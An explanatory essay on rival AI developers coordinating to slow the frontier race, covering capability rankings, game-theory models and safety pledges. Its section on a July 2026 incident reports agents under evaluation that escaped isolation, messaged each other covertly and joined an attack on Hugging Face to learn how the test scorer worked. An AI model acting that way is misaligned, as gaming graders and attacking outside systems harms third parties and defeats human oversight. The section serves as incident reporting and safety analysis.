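# Collective action by rival AI developers to change the race between them

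## What is the race among AI developers, and what would it mean to change it?

The AI race is the competition among a small group of companies to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems before their rivals do. These companies, called frontier developers, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. No one has defined what would count as winning. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists several goals that the companies seem to pursue at once: artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do), AI that improves itself, scarce researchers, the best model on the market, and the top score on some test. He adds that the companies avoid the word "race" in public. Their leaders still complain about its effects. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026),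 warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, making the dangers of AI more acute.

### Who is racing, and how close they are

Five American companies matter most. OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google DeepMind makes Gemini, Meta makes Muse, and Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, makes Grok. The leading Chinese developers are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On scores up to June 2026, all nine companies were within about 12 points of one another.

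| Developer | Country | Leading model, June 2026 | Score | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | – |
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0.3 |
| Google DeepMind | US | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 6.2 |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6.7 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 8.1 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 8.6 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 9.9 |
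| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 11.6 |
| xAI | US | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 12.4 |

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, Google's gap in June was equal to roughly five months of progress, and xAI's twelve-point gap was equal to ten or eleven. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic was too small for the index to measure, since Epoch's margin of error for each company ran from about 158 to 170.

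The conversion from points to months is rough. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points since January 2026. The 14-point rule would convert that to seven months, but the average delay was only four. The two measures can differ because scores rise in jumps. Epoch AI also measured the delay for Chinese models directly, using data from 2023 to December 2025, and found that it averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. US models led the index throughout that period.

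By November 2026 the two leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, had moved up together. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, put their best public models level at about 174 on one index and called the frontier a two-horse race. The order below them depends on who measures and when. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third on a rival index, followed by SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Z.ai and then Google, but by mid-November Google had released four new Gemini models.

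The lead also changes often. GPT-4 held first place for about a year after its release in March 2023. Since February 2024 the lead has changed 17 times, and the median leading model has held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. In November 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships within ten days, according to the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala counted 44 major models from those three companies and Meta between January and 18 November in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026).

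A developer that holds back a finished model for two months of extra tests therefore has a good chance of releasing it in second place. That is expensive because Anthropic and OpenAI need future sales to cover most of what they have committed to pay for computing power. Parekh puts these commitments at about $895 billion for Anthropic and about $750 billion for OpenAI, each roughly eleven times the company's annual revenue at the current rate.

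### How rivalry turns into haste

Race dynamics are the pressure on each developer to move faster or take less care because its rivals might. The same pressure can lead two newspapers with the same scoop to print it before checking it, because each fears the other will print first.

The pressure creates a collective action problem, in which each party does better by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated. Similarly, anyone who stands up at a concert sees better, but once everybody is standing, nobody sees better than before. In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of a review he wrote with Seth Baum, de Neufville (2021) separates races, where each company's interest conflicts with the group's, from coordination problems, such as settling on a common technical platform. In coordination problems, those interests mostly match, so companies can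 agree more easily.

How far they diverge depends partly on what is at stake. De Neufville asks whether a provider can restrict a good to those who pay for it, and whether one person's use leaves less for others. First place in a market is scarce because only one company can hold it. Protection from a dangerous AI system, by contrast, reaches everyone, including companies that did nothing to bring it about. This encourages free riding, which means benefiting from other people's cooperation without contributing to it. For example, a shopkeeper who pays nothing towards a street's night watchman still benefits, because the watchman guards his shop too.

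De Neufville also asks whether the outcome depends on one actor or on many. If a single careless system could do widespread damage, it is not enough for four companies out of five to be careful, and the fifth has the most to gain from going faster.

Moving fast also has benefits. De Neufville grants that a race could bring useful forms of AI sooner. Amodei, who wants to slow down, mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

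Developers can respond to race dynamics with voluntary commitments or binding mechanisms. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no court, regulator or contract partner can enforce as such. A binding mechanism penalises a developer for breaking a rule or blocks it from doing so, and the developer cannot waive the penalty or the block. A lorry's speed limiter is a block of this kind, because it keeps the lorry to the limit even when the driver is late.

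### When AI builds the next AI

People worry about the speed of AI development partly because recursive self-improvement could increase it. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. A model that can write code and run experiments helps its developer train a successor. The successor does more of that work in less time, so the next model arrives even sooner.

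A hypothetical example shows why this makes the pace of development a safety question. Suppose a developer needs twelve months to build a new model and four months to test it and fix the problems found, and each new model cuts the building time by a third. The next three models then take 8 months, a little over 5, and about three and a half to build. By the fourth model, testing takes longer than building. The developer must either wait or use a model that nobody has finished checking to help build the next one.

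AI will probably speed up the testing too, to some extent, but a company that relies on AI to check AI must first know that it can trust the checker. Some of the work is also slow for reasons unrelated to computing. Amodei wants outside evaluators to confirm that a model is safe, and he wants the public to have time to decide how people may use the technology. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about how capable systems go wrong. But he argues that an extra year or two spent now on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend) could greatly reduce the risk.

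He dates the acceleration to about the summer of 2026, but he heads a company that sells these systems, so he is not a neutral source. Some independent evidence supports an acceleration. The best score on Epoch's index rose from about 161 in April to about 174 in November, a gain of 13 points in seven months compared with a trend of 14 a year. (The comparison is loose because Epoch sometimes revises old scores.) Parekh describes a similar break in OpenAI's own measure of how well its models predict the next word of a text, which improved about five times as much in 2026 as in the previous three years together. Both measures are consistent with a speed-up, but they do not separate the work that AI did from the effect of more chips, money and staff. The claim that self-improvement is the main cause therefore still rests largely on what developers report about their own laboratories.

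### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran many copies of them as agents, programs that work through a long task without supervision, and meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. They concluded from the agents' logs that the agents attacked mainly to work out how the test's automatic scorer operated, not to steal answers.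 OpenAI's technical report dates the break-in to 11–13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July. An internal team had already seen agents passing messages in late May, and on 27 June the staff on call saw the message board and advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. The outside investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they state that it made no important cuts beyond those they flag.

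OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and wrote that safeguards must stay ahead of the risks, "including pacing capabilities when needed". Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, thought the world might not get another such warning. Amodei said the incident and recursive self-improvement had convinced him that the industry must slow down. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay within nine hours.

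The incident is less closely linked to the race than those reactions suggest. OpenAI traced the agents' behaviour to cheating for reward, persistence at tasks that looked impossible, unauthorised communication, and the spread of goals from one agent to another. It did not cite pressure from rivals. Amodei's argument is about what could happen next. Other companies, including his own, have had similar though milder incidents, and he fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. If he is even roughly right, the danger is that capabilities will grow faster than developers can repair the faults. Competition does matter here, because a rival can pull ahead while a developer stops to make repairs.

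### Changing conduct and changing structure

Joint action among developers can change their conduct, so that everyone takes more care, or change the competitive structure, which determines what a developer gains by taking less care. Structure covers the number of rivals, how close they are in the race, what the winner gains, and who controls money and computing power.

Suppose that two developers each have a model that needs three months of safety tests, and that a customer will sign a billion-dollar contract with whichever delivers first. If both promise to run the tests in full, they change conduct. The billion dollars is still there for whichever of them quietly skips the last month, and each of them knows it. If they agree instead to split the contract equally, whoever delivers first, they change structure: haste no longer earns anything extra. (Competition law may well forbid such a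 bargain, which is a large part of the difficulty.)

Changing developers' conduct and changing the structure of the race can overlap. A heavy fine for skipping the tests targets conduct, but it works by changing what a developer stands to gain. Amodei's plan includes both kinds of change. He committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with ongoing access close to that of an employee. They affect conduct by making carelessness harder to hide. He also wants developers in democratic countries to agree to limit the rate of unchecked progress. If everyone kept to the limit, the structure of the race would change, because nobody could win by speed alone. He concedes that some such coordination is legally difficult and will need government support.

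Siegler compares a slowdown to the caution flag in Formula 1, when drivers line up behind a safety car and nobody may overtake. The flag works because drivers gain nothing by going faster while it is out. It also preserves the order of the cars, which benefits the leader most, and a deal among the leading AI companies could preserve their order too. The comparison does not fit AI very well yet. Siegler pointed out in August 2026 that the developers had no formal agreement to slow down, and a caution flag is of little use if it applies to only some of the cars. Amodei, quoted by Berkowitz, accepts that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over authoritarian rivals, chiefly China. By Epoch's figures, that lead has averaged seven months.

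This leaves three questions. What can rival developers achieve by acting together, and can they change the structure of the race or only their conduct within it? What justifies such action when the companies setting the terms would profit from them? And what would make a developer keep an agreement when it would rather break it?

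## Why does no developer slow down alone?

Free riding and the fear of being overtaken both push a developer to keep going when it would rather slow down. A small game with invented numbers can show how strong this pressure is and what would outweigh it.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers are racing to build the same powerful AI system. The winner gets a prize worth 100 unless the system causes a catastrophe, in which case neither gets the prize and each loses 50, regardless of who was to blame. Each developer chooses either to be careful or to rush.

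- If both are careful, each wins half the time, and the risk of catastrophe is 5%.
- If one rushes, it wins 80% of the time, and the risk is 20%.
- If both rush, neither gets ahead, so each still wins half the time, but the risk is 35%.

If both developers are careful, there is a 95% chance of no catastrophe, and each wins 100 in half of those cases, which is worth 47.5 on average. Subtracting 2.5 for the 5% chance of losing 50 leaves 45. If only one rushes, it gets 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 54, and its careful rival gets 0.8 × 0.2 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 6. If both rush, each gets 0.65 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.35 × 50 = 15.

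| A developer's expected payoff | If its rival is careful | If its rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| If it is careful | 45 | 6 |
| If it rushes | 54 | 15 |

A developer gets 9 more by rushing whether its rival rushes or is careful, so both rush and get 15 each, although each would have got 45 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to be careful do not help, because a developer that fully believes its rival's promise still gains 9 by rushing.

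Rushing yields 9 more than care in both columns, so any expected penalty above 9 would make care the better choice whatever the rival does. If the authorities catch every rusher, a fine of 10 is enough, because it cuts the rusher's payoffs to 44 and 5, just below the 45 and 6 from care. If they catch only 30%, the fine has to be above 30, because a fine of 30 costs a rusher 9 on average. If they catch 10%, it has to be above 90, which is nearly the whole prize.

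Fear of the catastrophe could deter developers from rushing, as a fine would. Rushing adds 16.5 to a developer's expected winnings and 15 percentage points to the risk, whatever its rival does. If the loss from a catastrophe exceeds 110, the added risk outweighs the gain (15% of 110 is 16.5), and care is the better choice even without punishment.

However, developers may disagree about the size of the loss. If one puts it at 150 and its rival puts it at 50, the first will be careful, and the second will rush and win four times out of five. They may also disagree about the risk. A developer that thinks each rusher adds only five points to the risk, instead of 15, has no reason to be careful until the loss exceeds 490. Disagreement about the danger is therefore part of the problem, and the developer that worries least has the most to gain from it.

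### Does a worse catastrophe deter anyone?

The threshold of 110 depends on the assumption that a developer makes the catastrophe less likely by taking care. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) drops this assumption. In its model, two players are each ready to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). Whoever deploys first takes most or all of the prize if the system is safe, and both suffer equally if it is not. Each player compares deploying first with letting its rival deploy first. The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same either way, so it does not affect the choice.

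In Tan's model, players deploy as soon as the prize is larger than I / ((1 − 2S)π), where I is the cost of deploying, S is the runner-up's share of the prize and π is the chance that the system is safe. The size of the catastrophe does not affect this threshold. If deploying costs 10, the runner-up gets nothing and the system has an 80% chance of being safe, players deploy once the prize passes 12.5. For the gamble to be worth taking in its own right, the prize would have to be at least 25 if a catastrophe causes a loss of 50, and at least 137.5 if the loss is 500. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", and it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

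The same thing happens in the two-developer game if the risk is 35% whenever the rival rushes, whether or not the developer itself rushes. Rushing is then worth 19.5 more than care, however large the loss. Tan contrasts his result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which players cooperate once the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Players in that model choose before the race begins, while Tan's choose when it is nearly over.

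Whether a large danger deters developers therefore depends on whether one developer's care reduces the total risk. Tan assumes that if one player holds back, the other deploys at that same moment with the same chance of disaster. That may describe two companies about to release finished systems, but it doesn't fit companies that still have months of training and testing ahead as well, because extra care during those months can make at least one of the systems safer. In Tan's model, the chance of safety rises with the time spent on research, so both players would be safer if both waited.

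### More rivals and more enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known model of a careless AI race, and it long predates the current race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team's capability is set at random between 0 and a maximum μ. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

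A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Teams in this model can improve their chance of winning by giving up safety. When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one in n when there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at total safety if that figure is above 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

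Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability and when each team knows everyone's. If μ is 1, so that skill and precautions count equally, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
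| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

These percentages depend heavily on μ, so the pattern matters more than the exact values, which are not forecasts. Adding teams raises the risk in every pair of columns, and so does increasing enmity. Extra teams make the race safer in one case, when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

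*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) looks at how companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of "doom" but delays the system. When more companies share a fixed pool of resources, each puts a larger proportion of its share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and doom is more likely.

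The three economists also found that a company can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, companies still race, even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), her department at the University of Chicago, that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The same thing happens in the two-developer game within a small range of values. For example, if the loss from catastrophe is 100, two rushing developers can each expect to lose 2.5, but a developer that is careful while its rival rushes can expect to lose 4.

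Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer if the number of companies is below the critical number, because they spend part of the extra money on safety, but it raises the risk if there are more companies than that. Restricting computing power could therefore make AGI less safe if only two or three companies were in the race.

In the Chicago model, unlike in the two-developer game, one company can slow the race by acting first. If it credibly commits to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too. In the two-developer game the rival keeps rushing, partly because it has only two options, whereas real companies can slow down a little. A commitment is not credible if the company can quietly reverse it next month.

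More companies do not mean more danger in every model. Polborn (2025), one of the three economists, had earlier studied players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it goes past some unknown limit. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, but further competitors make everyone less reckless, possibly because each player has a smaller chance of winning but still faces all the risk it adds. Competition is more dangerous than a single developer in both models, but we can't tell from them whether five frontier developers are more dangerous than three. Polborn also found that the most reckless player alone determines which levels of risk are possible, which is a problem if developers disagree about the danger.

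Developers sometimes do better by waiting, although the argument so far assumes that they gain by being first. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) modelled two companies that can either launch a system at once or test it for a period first. A launch reveals whether the system is safe, and because rival systems are built in similar ways, the other company also learns something about its own. When the chance of an unsafe system is fairly low, competition can push both companies to launch too early. At a higher risk, each may wait, hoping that the other will launch first and find the problems. At a still higher risk, neither launches. The race to the bottom is therefore most likely when a system is probably, but not certainly, safe and the first company to launch keeps a large share of the market.

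### What rivals know about one another

In the table of risks from *Racing to the Precipice*, risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When every team knows everyone's capability, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, so the leader is less careful when a rival is close behind. On this account, the public rankings that put OpenAI and Anthropic almost level in June 2026 were themselves a source of danger.

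However, the teams in that model choose their level of safety once and never see what the others chose, while real developers can watch one another and react. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two companies that advance at the same speed until they stop for good. Each extra step raises the risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. When the risk is low compared with the profit from another step, a company continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it wants to stop only if its rival stops too.

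If each company sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a company that stops knows its rival will notice and then have no reason to continue. When the news travels slowly, this reasoning fails, and both may continue until disaster. Neither company stops if each thinks the other is likely to be the kind that never stops. With moderate trust, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster, and faster news can even do harm at first, because it tempts each company to wait for the other to stop.

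Information about how strong a rival is, such as a leaked test score that shows it catching up, can thus make a race more dangerous. Information about what the rival is doing can make the race safer, for example when an outside assessor confirms that a company has paused a training run.

Some public statements suggest that developers see themselves in a position like the high-risk one. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. If they meant it, their problem is easier than the prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer gains by rushing even when it is sure that its rival will be careful. (It costs nothing to say so on a stage, of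 course.)

Evidence of danger could bring rivals' beliefs closer together, but only if the rivals trust it. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, considers two laboratories that each have a private system for detecting signs of danger. Each decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A laboratory that receives a warning has to judge whether its rival is exaggerating to make it slow down.

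This suspicion can make a warning much less credible. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new training method is dangerous. If it is dangerous, the laboratory that discovers the danger always warns its rival. If it is safe, the laboratory warns its rival anyway half the time, to make it waste two months on tests. Out of 100 such cases, ten produce a true warning and 45 produce a false one. A rival that receives a warning should therefore put the chance of danger at only 18%, even though the laboratory never conceals a real danger.

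The ICML paper has two main results. The first is a "hysteresis trap", in which laboratories afraid of losing their place in the race set too high a threshold of risk for acting, so even a compelling warning fails to produce joint action. The second is that a laboratory that discloses only its most alarming evidence, to make a warning sound more serious, can destroy trust in whatever evidence it shares. A warning is most credible when the laboratory receiving it is close to being able to verify the evidence itself, but the laboratory furthest ahead will usually meet a new danger first, when its rivals are least able to check.

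### Five things that make cooperation easier

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, identified five factors that would make companies more willing to cooperate on safety. By cooperation they meant keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety, on the understanding that others would do the same. Companies could still compete on everything else. Each factor corresponds to a number in the two-developer game.

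| Factor | What it means | In the game | What could strengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each developer expects the other to be careful | The chance it gives to the rival's being careful | Openness about plans and conduct |
| Shared upside | Both gain more when both are careful | Raise the 45 | Customers who pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | Being careful alone costs less | Raise the 6 | A smaller gap between winning and losing |
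| Low advantage | Rushing alone gains less | Lower the 54 | Fines, liability, customers who avoid unsafe products |
| Shared downside | Both lose more when both rush | Lower the 15 | Fines and liability for everyone who rushes |

In the original game, trusting a rival doesn't change a developer's best choice, because it gets 9 more by rushing whatever the rival does. Suppose that customers punish a careless winner, so that a lone rusher gets 40 instead of 54. A developer that expects its rival to be careful then does better by being careful too, getting 45 rather than 40, but one that expects its rival to rush still does better by rushing. Being careful is the better choice if the developer thinks there is more than about a 64% chance that its rival will be careful. Trust now matters because the incentives have changed, and Askell and her co-authors argue that better incentives and greater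 trust can then strengthen each other. The process also works in reverse, because when one company loses trust in the others, they have a reason to trust it less.

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not usually cut safety to beat one another. Askell and colleagues think this is probably because regulation, liability and market forces already make drug companies pay for much of the harm that unsafe products cause. All these pressures are weaker for AI companies. Customers find it hard to judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its total assets. Two companies have even more to gain from rushing when neither is far ahead.

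A single game makes cooperation look harder than it is, because companies that meet again can punish one another. Suppose the two developers play many rounds, and each responds to a rival's rushing by rushing in every later round. A developer that rushes then gains 9 once but loses 30 in each later round. Rushing stops being worthwhile once the chance that each round leads to another reaches about 23%. This works only if the rival notices the rushing and the first victory does not end the contest. Fast AI progress threatens the second condition. Askell and her colleagues warned that if progress were rapid enough, the race would look more like a single game, with no later round in which to retaliate.

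A second model, in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), makes a similar case without a government. Two companies can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. A disaster that would end both companies' profits is possible only when AI capabilities get ahead of safety, and it becomes more likely as the gap widens. Racing is the only stable outcome when the danger is low, while mutual pacing is stable and racing is not when the danger is high. In between, either can last, depending on what each company expects of the other. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research is faster and when companies are more willing to wait for their profits.

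Voluntary pacing can work in this model even though the companies care only about their own profits, but only if each reacts quickly to the other. The model also covers companies that hide new capabilities until release. The longer the delay before release, the bigger the lead a company can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to speed up. A company that stops releasing AI models but keeps training them may therefore weaken the pacing it appears to support.

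### The race to the top

Anthropic has long argued, more optimistically, that one careful company can lead the others to be more careful too. Amodei (2026) calls this the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. If Anthropic publishes a technical method that makes models safer, other companies can adopt it. If it shares detailed risk analyses, the public can oversee the industry better. And if responsible practices attract good researchers, other companies have to match those practices or lose researchers. In terms of the game, recruits and customers who prefer a careful company add to the payoff from care. If they add more than 9, a company does better by being careful, even without a fine.

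Amodei's evidence comes mainly from hiring. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice, and the same sometimes happens with customers and the media. He adds that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

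This is plausible, but it is thin evidence for so large a claim. Amodei names neither the practices nor the companies, and his account does not show whether the rivals changed their conduct or only expressed interest. The mechanism should also work better for kinds of care that candidates can see. They can check whether a company publishes risk reports, but they cannot easily tell whether it skipped the last month of tests on an unreleased model, which is where the pressure to rush is greatest.

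The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the hiring effect is usually good. But a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may name a practice because Anthropic likes to hear it, he says, which gives other companies a false idea of what matters to recruits. His larger objection is that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to run its race to the top, and so encourages others to join both races. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff because the standard at the top is still far too low.

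Amodei concedes part of this. He writes that a leading company can do more to pull others up, but also accelerates the field by being ahead. He says Anthropic has tried to manage this tension for six years, with many mistakes, and that its record supports the strategy overall. He also accepts that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, which Mowshowitz takes as a reason not to seek the lead at all.

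*Racing to the Precipice* gives some support for wanting to lead, since a team that knows it is far ahead can take more safety precautions and still win. But this requires a large lead, which Anthropic does not have over OpenAI. To get one, Anthropic would have to go faster, and OpenAI would then have good reason to speed up too.

Tan calls another risk the "saviour premium". A developer that believes its own system is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to finish first, equal to the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference in safety. If it gives itself a 90% chance of building a safe system and its rival 80%, that extra reason is worth 5 when the loss is 50, and 50 when the loss is 500. The more such a developer fears a catastrophe, the more reason it has to hurry. Amodei says that the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.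 But in the same essay he rejects a pause, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which applies the same kind of reasoning to countries. Any developer can reason this way about its rivals, and if two of them each believe they are the safer one, at least one is hurrying for no good reason.

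## What have rival developers promised, and did the promises hold?

Frontier developers have made many promises since 2023 and kept some of them, although promises alone change nothing in the two-developer game. The early promises were mostly about how carefully a company tests, guards and describes its models. Joint statements began to address the pace of development only in 2026.

### The White House pledges of 2023

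In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI (White House fact sheet, 2023). In July those four companies, together with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, made voluntary commitments. The administration presented them in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* as one step, with an executive order and legislation to follow. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Musk's xAI is not among the 16 companies.

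Each company promised to:

1. have its own staff and outsiders attack its models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming
2. share information about risks with other companies and with governments
3. protect its unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run
4. reward outsiders who report weaknesses
5. help users to recognise sound and images made by AI
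6. publish what its models can and cannot do, and how it tested them
7. study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. use AI on large problems such as climate change and cancer.

Nothing on the list limits how fast a company may build. The July version also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could have skipped all of these precautions for a model as powerful as GPT-4 and released it without breaking its promise. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best model.

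*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the companies had kept their promises. The team turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no tests and applied each to all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

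The average score was 53%. OpenAI passed 25 of the 30 tests (83%), Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Those six were also the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. The other ten averaged 41%, and Apple came last with 13%.

Companies did best where a promise cost them little. All 16 reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising. They averaged 92% on marking AI-made sound and images, but half of them make no such models and so had little to do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. On protecting model weights, 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper gives the average for that promise as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the scores it reports for individual companies.)

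Wang and colleagues' scores measure what companies can show they did, which may be more or less than what they actually did. A company can score zero without having broken its word, because only the sixth promise committed companies to publishing anything, and publishing details of security measures helps attackers. Companies also got credit for useful steps even when they did other things that worked against them. Meta, for example, passed the test on protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms stops anyone from detecting some abuse.

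It is also unclear how much the promises changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories already worked in ways that fit the pledges. If so, those companies would have done some of what they pledged anyway.

The researchers attributed much of the uncertainty to how the commitments were designed. Nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept them, and some, such as the promise to "advance privacy", were so vague that it was unclear what would count as breaking them. The researchers recommended that future commitments state exactly what a company must do and what evidence would prove it had done so, and that companies report on their progress, for example after six months.

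### Promises that depend on rivals

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out what level of risk would be intolerable and how the company would keep its models below that level. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

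This promise went further than the White House pledges because it described a situation in which a company would have to stop. But each company wrote its own thresholds and could rewrite them. A promise to stop is also the hardest kind to keep in a race, because the developer that keeps it falls behind its rivals.

Developers soon made such promises conditional. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and that it would announce any such change publicly. Anthropic, which had promised to delay models that could pose a catastrophic risk, went further in February 2026. Under its new policy it would hold them back "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, citing Axios.

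That wording leaves the decision to Anthropic, because it depends on what the company believes, and sets no figure for a "significant" lead. In June 2026 Anthropic was level with OpenAI on Epoch AI's index, so a promise in these terms would not have made it hold anything back.

Unlike OpenAI's clause, which depends on how a rival behaves, Anthropic's depends on how close the rival is. Anthropic would be free of its promise if a competitor drew level, even if that competitor had tested every model for a year. If every developer adopted the same wording, it could never restrain two close rivals at once, because they could not both be well ahead of each other. The promise is therefore weakest in a close race, which is when *Racing to the Precipice* predicts that the leader will take the least care.

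Conditions of this kind are defensible when one developer's stopping would make nobody safer, as in Tan's model. But when one developer's safeguards still lower the total risk, as in the two-developer game, dropping them because a rival has dropped its own adds to the danger. A good clause would have to distinguish between these situations, and the words quoted from Anthropic's policy do not.

After weakening the pledge, Anthropic still withheld its most powerful model from the public and later released it, according to The Next Web's timeline of the company's first six months of 2026.

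Some supporters of safety frameworks, who never expected them to hold in every emergency, hoped that legislators would find it easier to require a precaution that many developers had already adopted voluntarily. On that view, weakening a pledge does harm even if the developer keeps behaving well, because it gives legislators a lower standard to copy.

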